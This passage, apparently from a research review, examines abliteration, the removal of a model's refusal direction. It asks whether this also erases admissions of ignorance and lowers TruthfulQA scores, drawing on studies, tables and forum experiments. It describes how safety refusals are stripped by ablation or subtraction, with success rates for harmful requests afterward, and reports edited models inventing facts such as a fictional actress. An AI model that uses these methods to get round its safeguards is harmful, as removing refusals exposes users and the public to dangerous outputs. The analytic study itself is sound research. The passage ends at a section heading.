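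These counts don't measure how many of the new responses were false. A model that no longer declines an incomplete request might invent the missing detail, or it might state an assumption and answer from that. The 11 categories also don't isolate questions about real but obscure facts. The closest are requests with no determinate answer, which don't test whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

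### Recognizing impossible questions

The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from questions that break a formal rule. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied why models answer such questions at all. Their examples include the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and the result of a line of Python that applies a text operation to a number, which produces an error. Models often respond with an ordinary-looking answer, such as 0 or "True".

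When a model answers an impossible question as if it were answerable, either it doesn't represent the impossibility, or it does but the representation doesn't influence its response. To find out which, Du and Hu matched impossible questions in mathematics and programming with answerable ones and computed the average difference in activations in 11 chat models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Before computing the difference, they removed the 100 main dimensions along which the answerable questions varied, to reduce interference from topic and format.

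The resulting direction distinguished impossible questions from answerable ones before the model had written anything. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the impossible one scored higher about 94% of the time on average. The models therefore encoded usable information about whether a question was impossible, even when they went on to answer it.

This recognition direction was almost orthogonal to the refusal direction. Across the 11 models and two subjects, the average cosine was 0.087 and the highest was 0.130. By the same arithmetic, ablating the refusal direction would directly remove less than 1% of the recognition signal at the average cosine.

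If the 100 dimensions are kept, the average cosine rises to 0.240 and the highest to 0.781. Du and Hu plausibly attribute most of this increase to topic, format and sentence structure. But the unreduced direction also distinguished impossible questions quite well, at about 91%. If a model's later layers partly use those shared dimensions to detect impossibility, ablation could disrupt that detection more than the lower cosine obtained without them implies.

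The recognition and refusal directions might have a low cosine similarity only because recognising a problem differs from responding to it. Du and Hu therefore also compared impossible questions where the model pointed out a problem with those where it just answered. The direction between these two groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction, but only 0.08 with the refusal direction. So in this setting, pointing out a problem also seems largely separate from safety refusal.

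One likely reason is that the models hardly ever refused impossible questions without explanation. Du and Hu found essentially no refusal-only responses in samples of 50 impossible questions for each combination of model and subject. When the models did detect the problem, they tended to explain it. A reply that the cotangent is undefined is closer to a correct answer than to "I'm sorry, I can't help", and may not need the refusal mechanism at all.

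Steering showed that the recognition direction can influence what models write, at least in some cases. In Mistral 7B, adding it on answerable questions increased the model's rate of objection by 33–35 percentage points more than adding a random direction did. On impossible questions that the model had handled properly, subtracting it removed the objection 38–44 percentage points more often than subtracting a random direction did. Results for the other three models were less consistent, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for mathematics in Qwen3 14B. Language models helped to label the responses, and no person checked every label.

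The gap between recognition and refusal also seems to exist before chat training. In six comparisons of chat models with pre-trained ones, the cosine between the two was on average only 0.037 higher in the chat models. So in those models, learning to refuse harmful requests did not connect the recognition of impossible questions to refusal.

None of this settles what happens when a model lacks a fact. Du and Hu tried a third set of questions, about short passages that did not contain the answer, but the four models they steered almost never abstained on these even before steering, so they could not measure whether subtracting the direction would reduce abstention. A passage that doesn't contain the answer is also a different case from a model that doesn't remember who wrote an obscure novel.

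### How different triggers can feed a shared step

Distinct directions are compatible with a common mechanism if a later layer combines them. Suppose that a model has one direction for harm and another, orthogonal to it, for missing knowledge. A later layer adds half of the reading along each, and the model declines when the total is above 3. The numbers are invented, but they show how steering and ablation can give different impressions of the same model:

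| Prompt (harm reading, missing-knowledge reading) | Original total | After adding 8 along either direction | After ablating the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request (10, 0) | 5, declines | 9, declines | 0, answers |
| Invented novel (0, 10) | 5, declines | 9, declines | 5, declines |
| Ordinary question (0, 0) | 0, answers | 4, declines | 0, answers |

The model has two triggers for declining and one later step that they share, so steering or ablation alone could lead a researcher to a conclusion that is only partly right. Steering might suggest a single mechanism, because adding either direction makes the model decline everything. But ablating the harm direction affects only the dangerous request, so a researcher who used only ablation might conclude that there are two separate mechanisms.

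Suppose the later layer writes its total along a third direction, and this makes an apology likely. Ablating that third direction would also stop the model from declining the question about the invented novel, even though the direction is orthogonal to the one for missing knowledge. Wollschläger and colleagues' test of representational independence is designed to detect this kind of dependence. A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests would probably be a mix of the harm direction and the third direction, in proportions that vary with the model and the prompts.

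This reading fits the results of Joad and colleagues best. It explains why steering had similar effects and why ablating a safety direction removed some, but not all, non-safety refusals. It can also fit Du and Hu's results if the later layer gives almost no weight to impossibility, so that the model has the signal but doesn't decline because of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two triggers are clear, but the shared step remains a conjecture.

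Son and colleagues' results fit if the shared step comes before the last layers. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, not in the last layers, as we would expect if the shared step came at the very end. The grounds for declining became distinct near the end, so later layers would supply the wording that suits each ground.

On this reading, abliteration is more likely to affect admissions of ignorance that work like refusals, such as an apology for being unable to find a person, than corrections such as "that function is undefined", because the refusal-like admissions are more likely to depend on the shared step. The cosines and steering experiments can't show how often ablation turns these admissions into hallucinations. Measuring that requires ablating the refusal direction, asking the model questions it cannot answer, and reading its responses.

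## Does ablating the refusal direction stop a model from saying it does not know?

Ablating the refusal direction does not necessarily stop a model from admitting ignorance. In the most direct test so far, ablation removed most of a Llama model's safety refusals, but the model still said it did not know roughly as often as before. A study of a Qwen model found that subtracting a similar direction made the model abstain less often and, in one example, invent an actress. These results appear to conflict, but ablation and subtraction can have very different effects on how a model processes a harmless question, which may explain much of the difference.

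### Ablation that left "I don't know" in place

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), a workshop paper, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta. Aaliyan computed one direction for safety refusal and another for epistemic abstention, each from the average difference between contrasting prompts. The main experiment ablated one direction and checked whether the other behaviour broke down. Aaliyan tried several strengths and sets of layers. The one that removed the most safety refusals had these effects:

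| Behaviour | Before ablating the safety direction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Epistemic abstention | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Abstention rose by six percentage points after ablation. If a single mechanism produced both behaviours, abstention should have fallen steeply along with refusal. The rise is not good evidence that ablation makes a model more candid, because the 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero.

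The same uncertainty means that ablation could have modestly reduced abstention. All four rates are multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 prompts of each kind, though other numbers would fit too. If there were 50, and if we treat the two runs as independent, the interval for the change in abstention would run from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 20. The true interval may be narrower, since asking the same questions before and after ablation removes some of the noise. A test of this size can rule out a drop as large as the 82-point fall in safety refusals, but it could miss a five-point fall.

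The prompts may also have been easy to abstain on. The model abstained on 82% of them before any ablation. In an informal experiment with SelfAware, a collection that includes subjective, hypothetical and future-related questions, the same Llama model abstained on only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. These figures are rough, because a small language model labelled the responses and the experimenter checked only 15 of the labels, but the gap from 82% is large. Ablation might turn borderline abstentions into guesses while leaving firm ones intact, and a test made mostly of firm ones would barely show the change.

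Aaliyan also compared the safety and epistemic directions at every layer of the Llama model. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. Ablating the safety direction would therefore directly remove about 0.2% of the signal along the epistemic direction at the average cosine, and 3.3% at the highest. The two directions were most effective at different depths in the network.

Two other models showed a similar separation. At the layer where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3 8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B. But a low cosine doesn't establish how ablation would affect abstention in those models. In one test of Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues removed roughly half or more of the non-safety refusals by ablating a safety direction, even though the cosines were fairly low.

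### Subtraction that led a model to invent an answer

The contrary evidence comes from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa. They mainly studied Qwen3 4B, a small Alibaba model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They computed directions for three reasons to abstain: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful.

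They wrote their prompts in pairs that differed only in the part that should make the model abstain:

| Reason to abstain | Prompt that calls for abstention | Matching answerable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
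| Harm | A request for help with a harmful act | The same form of request about a harmless act |

This design keeps most differences in wording out of the directions, but some differences in subject matter remain because swapping a harmful act for a harmless one changes what the request is about. The language model Kimi-K3 both wrote and checked the pairs, so any blind spots it has could affect both steps.

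Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, generating every response three times. They measured the abstention rate, which is the share of prompts calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable prompts on which it abstains. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, using the instructions that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for their benchmark.

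Before any steering, the model declined every harmful request and seldom declined an answerable prompt. Adding the directions at some middle layers made it abstain more on ambiguous questions and questions beyond its knowledge, but also on questions it should have answered. Subtracting each direction reduced abstention in that direction's own category. Subtraction could do little to improve the model's answers to ordinary questions because it seldom declined them to begin with.

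Subtraction also had effects outside each direction's own category:

- Subtracting the harm direction also reduced abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about unknown entities.
- Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction also reduced both of the other kinds of abstention.
- Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on unknown entities, but had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests.

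Itai and colleagues plot these changes as curves across the model's layers and don't give a single rate for each direction, so there is no figure to compare directly with Aaliyan's six-point rise.

One of their examples shows how an edit aimed at safety could produce a hallucination. They asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. Before the edit, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall anyone by that name, and its answer expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted the harm direction, the model wrote in its reasoning that Trenton was one of the main characters and was played by Emily Lacey, an actress who is also invented. It then wrote "Let me verify", repeated the name and gave it as the final answer. The question was harmless, so a safety filter would have had no reason to intervene.

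Subtracting the other directions produced similar errors. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the original model replied that Pineworth was not a real nation. With the ambiguity direction subtracted, it credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

These examples were chosen as illustrations, and the judge recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were true. We therefore know that the model abstained less, but not how often it made a false statement instead. For questions about invented people and places, though, almost any direct answer is false unless it points out that the subject doesn't exist.

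Two checks make the steering result more credible. Steering with random directions of the same size had no clear effect on the abstention or over-abstention rate, although this control used only one run. Turning off the model's written reasoning also made little difference. Across layers, results with and without it correlated at 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention.

Itai and colleagues repeated the steering on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The average differences that define the directions are about a tenth as large in this model, so the researchers used smaller amounts. The effects again grew with the amount added or subtracted. This extends the finding to a second family of models, but both models are small, and the tests were in English. The test questions also came from the same process as the prompts used to compute the directions, so the effects might be weaker on questions people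 write for themselves.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured similar overlap between the directions. Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.190 between the missing-knowledge and harm directions, comparing each at the layer where it worked best. Aaliyan's highest cosine was 0.183. Aaliyan calls the directions "geometrically distinct", while Itai and colleagues emphasize that they share a component. Both descriptions are accurate, because a cosine near 0.19 is small but well beyond chance. The models' behaviour differed much more between the studies.

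| | Aaliyan | Itai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| Intervention | Ablated the safety direction | Subtracted a fixed amount of the harm direction |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Fell from 98% to 16% | Fell |
| Abstention when knowledge is missing | 82% before, 88% after; change not statistically significant | Fell |

**Ablation and subtraction.** Ablation removes only the component that is present, whereas subtraction removes the same amount from every activation. A question about an actress is harmless, so it may have only a small component along the harm direction. Suppose that its reading along that direction is 2, that its reading along the missing-knowledge direction is 6, and that the model abstains when the second reading is above 4. These numbers are invented. With a cosine of 0.19 between the directions, the two interventions would have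 different results:

| Intervention | Harm reading afterwards | Missing-knowledge reading afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6.00 | Abstains |
| Ablation | 0 | 5.62 | Abstains |
| Subtracting 16 | −14 | 2.96 | Names an actress |

The same model could therefore produce both studies' findings. Subtraction may also push the harm reading to a value the model rarely produces by itself, and later layers could respond to it in ways that have little to do with how the model normally decides whether to abstain. The random-direction control doesn't rule this out, because a push in a random direction barely changes the harm reading.

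Whether subtraction went past zero depends on where the readings started. In Qwen3 4B, the average differences between prompts that call for abstention and those that don't reached about 100 at some layers. From the middle layers onward, the difference was larger for harm than for the other two categories. Subtracting 16 might therefore leave a harmful request with much of its harm reading, even though it pushed a harmless question well below its usual level. Ablation could also shift harmless questions considerably if their normal reading is far from zero, as Marshall and colleagues warned. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require ablating and subtracting the same direction in the same model.

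Differences between models could also matter. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from one set of harmful requests and measured refusals in a shared test pool. An early Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost about 60% of its refusals, Llama 3 8B lost 32%, and Gemma 2 9B lost 0.4%. If newer Qwen models resemble the early one, different kinds of refusal may be more closely connected in Qwen3 4B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Aaliyan's cosine of −0.039 for Qwen3 8B gives no sign of this, but it comes from different prompts and a different choice of layers.

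Differences in the layers targeted are less likely to explain the disagreement. Itai and colleagues steered one layer at a time, so later layers could restore what was subtracted. Aaliyan chose the strongest result from several sets of layers. A broader intervention would normally do more unintended damage, but the two studies found the opposite. However, 16% of safety refusals remained in Aaliyan's test, so the ablation was incomplete, and a more thorough one might also have reduced abstention.

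Itai and colleagues tested whether their paired prompts mattered by recomputing the directions from separately collected prompts. Steering along the new directions had smaller effects in all three categories, so careful pairing seems to produce a direction that controls abstention better. If Aaliyan's prompts differed in more incidental ways, the resulting directions could have been less effective. But ablating the safety direction still removed most refusals. The prompts could therefore explain why ablation did not affect abstention only if that direction captured mainly harmfulness and little of whatever step refusal and abstention share.

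A small sample could hide a modest fall in abstention in Aaliyan's test, but not a large one. A difference in judging could matter if an edit changed how a model expresses ignorance. For example, the edited model might write "No such character exists" instead of "I'm sorry, I have no information about her". A count of apologetic phrases would record this as a loss of abstention, but a more generous judge probably would not. Itai and colleagues used the generous definition of abstention from Kirichenko and colleagues, so a change of phrasing is unlikely to explain the fall they found.

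The difference between ablation and subtraction seems the most likely of these explanations, followed by differences between the models. If so, Aaliyan's result is the better guide to abliteration, because abliteration makes an ablation permanent. The Qwen result then shows a real risk for anyone who subtracts a refusal direction while a model runs, and a possible risk for people who use abliterated models.

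### What the weak epistemic direction leaves uncertain

Aaliyan also tried the reverse experiment, ablating the epistemic direction, but this had only a weak effect. Yet a linear probe trained on activations from the epistemic prompts classified new examples with perfect accuracy. The activations therefore contained information that separated the two kinds of prompt, but removing one direction did not effectively control whether the model abstained.

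A probe can succeed by using any consistent difference between prompts. If the unanswerable questions contain more unusual names, for example, a probe can detect the names even if they don't affect the model's response. The model may also encode its lack of knowledge along several directions, so later layers can still use that information after one direction is removed. Alternatively, abstention may depend mainly on a later step that the measured direction barely affects.

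*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared questions that Qwen3 1.7B declined for lack of knowledge with questions it answered wrongly. A direction computed by subtracting averages picked up the questions' topics and how recent their subjects were. A trained probe instead picked up how the model was about to begin its response, since almost all the model's admissions of ignorance opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. If the same thing happened in Llama, Aaliyan's direction may have partly tracked topics, which would help explain why ablating it did so little. The probe's perfect score might then reflect the response's planned wording more than any recognition of ignorance.

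In Llama 3.1 8B, too, a probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the model abstained on only about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. On average, the probe rated the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than those on which it abstained. The experiment did not ablate anything, so it can't show what would change the behaviour, but it does show that a probe can be accurate without identifying the signal that makes this model abstain.

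This weakens Aaliyan's geometric argument more than the behavioural one. The epistemic direction barely controls abstention, so its low cosine with the safety direction is weak evidence about how safety refusal relates to whatever does control abstention. The behavioural argument does not depend on the epistemic direction, because Aaliyan tested it by ablating the safety direction and counting how often the model abstained. Ablation removed most of Llama's safety refusals but left whatever made it abstain on those prompts largely intact.

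To show that abstention and safety refusal are independent, a researcher would also want to remove abstention and find that safety refusal survives. The weak epistemic direction leaves this half of the comparison unresolved, because an unchanged rate of safety refusal is uninformative if ablating the direction hardly affects abstention. Itai and colleagues did find a missing-knowledge direction that changed behaviour, and subtracting it also weakened refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting such a direction to make a model less hesitant about facts could therefore also make it less safe.

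### The missing test on published models

No one appears to have published a test of epistemic abstention on the abliterated models that people download. Aaliyan and Itai and colleagues intervened on original models. Tests of abliterated models have mostly measured refusals, general ability or truthfulness.

According to the LessWrong forum post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, many papers have found a small fall in TruthfulQA scores after careful abliteration. The multiple-choice version discussed there uses the probabilities a model gives to the test's answers. It can reveal a shift towards popular falsehoods, but not whether the model would say "I don't know" when a user asks about an obscure novel.

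Tests of refusal are no substitute for tests of abstention either. *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, another LessWrong post, compared an original model with two abliterated versions, one by huihui-ai and one by the post's author. The test used 39 prompts and counted any response containing a phrase such as "I can't", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. The original model produced such phrases on 35 prompts, the huihui-ai version on 7 and the author's version on none. The author acknowledged that the sample was small and that a missing phrase doesn't prove compliance, and read some of the responses to check.

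Counting refusal phrases can show that an edit removed refusals, but the same phrases often introduce an admission of ignorance. "I'm sorry, I can't find any record of that novel" would count as a refusal, even though a careful user would want that response. A developer who checks only whether these phrases become less frequent could therefore mistake a loss of abstention for progress. To notice the loss, the developer would have to include questions the model can't answer in the test and examine the responses to them separately.

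The laboratory results may not carry over to published models, partly because the makers of those models choose their own examples of refused requests. When Joad and colleagues computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 of their refusal categories, ablating it removed between 70% and 87% of the refusals in a shared test pool across three models. Ablating their general safety direction removed only 2% to 14% of the refusals in that pool, far less than safety directions removed in their other tests. If a community maker's examples include requests that a model declined because it lacked information, the maker might remove more epistemic abstention than Aaliyan did with a direction aimed at safety.

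Compression seems less likely to change the result. Aaliyan also computed the directions in a copy of Llama that stored each weight in four bits. They were almost the same as in the uncompressed model, with cosine similarities of 0.994 for safety and 0.978 for epistemic abstention. A compressed model could still abstain more or less often than the original, even with similar directions.

The closest evidence from published models is the decision task in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, where abliteration raised expressed confidence in one model family and lowered it in another. The effect on abstention could also differ between families, so testing a single abliterated model would not be enough.

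## How do scores on truthfulness tests change after abliteration?

Models usually score lower on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, after abliteration. Most reported drops are between 1 and 8 points out of 100, while scores on general knowledge mostly change by less than 2 points. A lower score usually means the edited model has become more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, relative to true answers. The score doesn't show why, because it depends on the wording of the answers as well as on what the model knows.

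### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly in the same way. Lin, Hilton and Evans created it to test whether language models repeat the misconceptions in their training text. The questions cover subjects such as superstitions, health, law and conspiracy theories. A model can be good at recalling obscure facts and still do badly, because the most familiar answer is often false.

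In the original version of the test, the model writes an answer and a judge decides whether it is true. Studies of abliteration mostly use two multiple-choice versions, MC1 and MC2, which take fewer resources to run. In both, the researcher supplies a list of answers and calculates how likely the model would be to write each one word for word, rather than asking it to write an answer or pick a letter.

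MC1 lists one true answer and several false ones for each question, and the score is the percentage of questions where the model assigns the true answer the highest probability. MC2 can list several true answers. The score for each question is the true answers' share of the total probability of all listed answers, and the overall score is the average across questions.

One of the questions asks what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. Here is a simplified list of answers, with invented figures for how an original model and an edited version might divide 100 units of probability among them:

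| Answer | True or false | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seeds pass through your digestive system | True | 30 | 27 |
| Nothing happens | True (MC2 only) | 20 | 20 |
| You grow watermelons in your stomach | False | 28 | 30 |
| You get sick | False | 22 | 23 |

On MC1, the original model gets the question right, because 30 is the highest figure. The edited model gets it wrong, because the answer about growing watermelons now comes first. On MC2, the score falls only from 50% to 47%. On another question, the true answer could lose a lot of probability but still come first, in which case MC2 would fall sharply and MC1 wouldn't change.

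### Scoring well without knowing the answers

A model can do well on TruthfulQA without knowing much. In the version where models write their own answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it says nothing false, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truth. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the answers were. A model that refuses to discuss a conspiracy theory before abliteration is likewise scored as truthful. After abliteration, it would lose some of the points it got for refusing if even a few of its new answers were false.

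MC1 and MC2 largely prevent this because they compare only the listed answers, but the wording can still give the true answer an advantage. True answers to questions about myths often deny something or add a qualification, such as "There is no evidence that...", while false ones are often more definite. A model that usually produces cautious wording would tend to assign higher probabilities to the true answers, whether or not it had learned the facts.

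Answer length also affects the score, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 0.001. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of only 0.3, would score higher, at about 0.008. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

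These weaknesses matter less when comparing an original model with its edited version, because the test uses the same lists for both. But an edit that changed only a model's tendency toward cautious phrasing could still change its score.

### Scores before and after abliteration

Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 chat models they edited, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

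Most of these falls could individually be due to chance, because they lie within the 99% confidence intervals. Chance is a less likely explanation for a fall in all 13 models. If each model's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 attempts. The real odds are less extreme, because the models answered the same questions and some are closely related. But Wollschläger and colleagues later found a fall in all seven of their models too.

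*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fall in TruthfulQA score, from 71.5 to 64.4, after Llama 3.3 70B was abliterated with Heretic. The researchers wanted to see whether abliteration would help staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, who use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries of legal documents. Models sometimes refuse this work because the documents describe violent and sexual crimes. After abliteration, refusals on a test made from the court's rulings fell from 6.8% to zero.

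Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, tested a related method on Llama 2 13B. The method reshapes activations instead of removing a direction. While the model runs, it makes the average and spread of the activations for harmful requests match those for harmless ones. The model's TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points.

The forum user described earlier, who compared two abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B on 39 refusal prompts, also tested them on TruthfulQA. Both scored 5 to 7 points lower than the original model.

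Two other results complicate this pattern. The publisher of an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B reports in the model's description that the model's truthfulness score rose by 2.4 points. A community comparison of Gemma 4 variants found losses ranging from almost nothing to 8.1 points.

| Model | Edited by | Scoring | Before | After | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 chat models | Arditi and colleagues | Multiple choice | Varies | Varies | −1.0 to −5.9 | Arditi and colleagues |
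| Llama 2 13B | Nanfack and colleagues | Probably MC2 | 43.95 | 41.78 | −2.17 | Nanfack and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wuhrmann and colleagues | Unclear | 71.5 | 64.4 | −7.1 | Wuhrmann and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 27B | huihui-ai | MC1 | 40.27 | 34.52 | −5.75 | Forum user |
| Qwen3.5 27B | huihui-ai | MC2 | 58.36 | 51.34 | −7.02 | Forum user |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Forum user | MC1 | 40.27 | 35.25 | −5.02 | Forum user |
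| Qwen3.5 27B | Forum user | MC2 | 58.36 | 52.20 | −6.16 | Forum user |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its publisher | Probably MC2 | 52.98 | 55.42 | +2.44 | Its publisher |
| Gemma 4 variants | Various | Unclear | Varies | Varies | About 0 to −8.1 | Community comparison |

"Probably MC2" is an inference from the scores themselves. MC1 is the percentage of the 817 questions answered correctly, and no whole number of correct answers gives a score such as 43.95% or 52.98%. The unedited Qwen model scores 18 points higher on MC2 than on MC1, so comparing an original model's MC1 score with an edited version's MC2 score would show a large improvement that didn't exist.

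The reported rise of 2.4 points in one model is weak evidence that abliteration can make a model more truthful. With 817 questions and about half of the answers right, the 95% interval for the difference between two MC1 scores is roughly 5 points either way, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. MC2 scores vary somewhat less, and using the same questions for both models reduces the noise further, but a rise this small could still easily be chance. Whoever made the edit also reported the figure.

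The Gemma 4 results are harder to dismiss as noise, because an 8-point loss is well outside that range. Losses evidently depend on the particular edit as well as on the model family. A loss near zero isn't always a sign of skilful editing, because an edit that fails to remove refusals may also do little damage. One of Young's edits to Gemma 4 31B left the model refusing more often than the original did. Truthfulness scores are therefore hard to interpret without refusal rates.

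In the court study, harmful requests from a standard test succeeded 14.5% of the time before Wuhrmann and colleagues edited the Llama model and 55.5% of the time afterward. They succeeded 82.5% of the time on a publicly available abliterated version of the same model. If truthfulness falls further as more refusal is removed, that version should do worse on TruthfulQA, but the study doesn't report a TruthfulQA score for it.

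### Changes in other abilities

General knowledge scores fall much less than TruthfulQA scores do. In the court study, the edited Llama model lost 0.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, from physics to law. It lost 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. It gained 0.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. The TruthfulQA loss was about ten times the next largest loss.

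*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a useful control, because it compares ablation of the refusal direction with ablation of a random one. The test used 1,000 MMLU questions and six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Original score (%) | Change with the refusal direction ablated | Change with a random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
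| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four of the six models scored slightly higher with the refusal direction ablated. Only Qwen3 32B changed by as much as 2 points, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. For most of these models, removing the refusal direction did not visibly harm general knowledge more than removing an arbitrary direction did. Running the same control on TruthfulQA would show whether the losses there are specific to removing the refusal direction.

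The effect on arithmetic is less predictable. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve, Arditi and colleagues found that their edited models did about as well as the originals. But Nanfack and colleagues' method lowered Llama 2 13B's score from 27.98% to 21.38%, a loss of almost a quarter of the problems it could solve before. This was three times its loss on TruthfulQA. The model also lost 2.2 points on a science test and only 0.3 on MMLU. Nanfack and colleagues describe the overall results as comparable to the original model's, which is fair for MMLU but not for arithmetic.

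One reason may be that small errors build up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but at 97% per step that falls to about 74%. An MMLU question needs only a single letter, so a slight disturbance is less likely to spoil the answer. The method may also matter, because reshaping the spread of activations changes more than removing one direction does.

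The checks that developers commonly use can miss such losses. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The intervention that so badly weakened Llama 2 13B's arithmetic raised its perplexity only from 8.01 to 8.41. Young found a similar problem with KL divergence. Many abliteration tools try to keep it low for the first token of the response, but a low value didn't guarantee that the model had kept its abilities. A first-token measurement can't detect a mistake halfway through a calculation or a change in how the model ranks complete answers on TruthfulQA.

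The edit did little harm to translations and may have improved summaries, which are the kind of work the court does. Three language models graded the translations on a five-point scale, and the edited model's average was 0.01 to 0.09 points lower, depending on the grader. A language model also checked whether summaries omitted or softened explicit details they should have kept, and it flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries and 3.7% of the edited model's.

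Wuhrmann and colleagues treat the result on summaries as tentative because their language-model judges agreed only moderately about what counted as softening, and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. But when they read examples themselves, they found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the edited model kept. A clerk might therefore get a more faithful summary from the model with the lower TruthfulQA score. The document contains the facts needed for a summary, whereas the model has to answer TruthfulQA questions from what it learned in training.

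### Questions close to refused subjects

Arditi and colleagues suggested that TruthfulQA scores fall because the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are closely related to subjects that models refuse to discuss. This is plausible, because a question about who was behind a terrorist attack probably has a larger refusal component for ablation to remove than one about watermelon seeds. Most MMLU questions are not closely related to refused subjects, which would explain why that score hardly changes.

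However, the loss of refusals can't directly lower MC1 or MC2 scores, because neither version of the test lets the model refuse. Ablation could lower them only by changing how the model ranks the listed answers. This could happen if the model uses some of the same internal signals to flag suspicious requests and doubtful claims.

If this explanation is right, most of the loss should come from questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and similar subjects, with little change on questions about food or superstitions. Checking this requires scores for each subject, not just an overall score. The contrast with MMLU is only weak support for the explanation, because the tests also differ in their wrong answers, which are popular beliefs in TruthfulQA but mostly not in MMLU.

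### Careful and crude editing

Careless editing could also explain the lower truthfulness scores. Many community models are made with simple scripts, and a better choice of direction might remove refusals without lowering truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction by searching and got a smaller loss in truthfulness, which gives this some support.

The forum user tested this explanation on Qwen3.5 27B. Huihui-ai had made its version of the model with a script that computes one refusal direction, at a depth set by a rule of thumb, and doesn't check what removing it does. The forum user made a second version with a procedure based on the one Arditi and colleagues used. This procedure computes many candidate directions and keeps one that stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and leaves responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged when removed. Before running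 the comparison, the user predicted that careless editing would account for about 75% of the loss.

The prediction was wrong. The original model answered 329 MC1 questions correctly, the crude version 282 and the careful version 288. The careful edit therefore avoided only 6 of the crude version's 47 net losses. On MC2, it avoided 0.86 of the 7.02 points the crude version lost. The careful version also removed refusals more thoroughly, so a weaker edit can't explain its smaller loss. The user concluded that about 88% of the loss was intrinsic to abliterating this model.

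That percentage is far too precise. A difference of 6 questions between the two versions could easily be chance, so the benefit of careful editing might be zero or much more than an eighth of the loss. The careful version's more thorough removal of refusals may also have reduced its truthfulness, which would hide part of the benefit. And if the published version's files were faulty, as some community models' files are, the edit did not cause all of its loss. This was an amateur experiment on one model, self-published without peer review or confidence intervals, and it is too weak to generalize to other models.

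But the main finding is more robust than the percentage. A careful edit, screened for its effect on harmless requests, still led to a net loss of 41 correct answers. In the court study, the score also fell by 7.1 points, even though Heretic searches for an edit that removes refusals while keeping KL divergence low. Careless editing can make the damage worse and probably explains some of the differences in score among the Gemma 4 variants, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in scores.

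### A shift towards popular falsehoods

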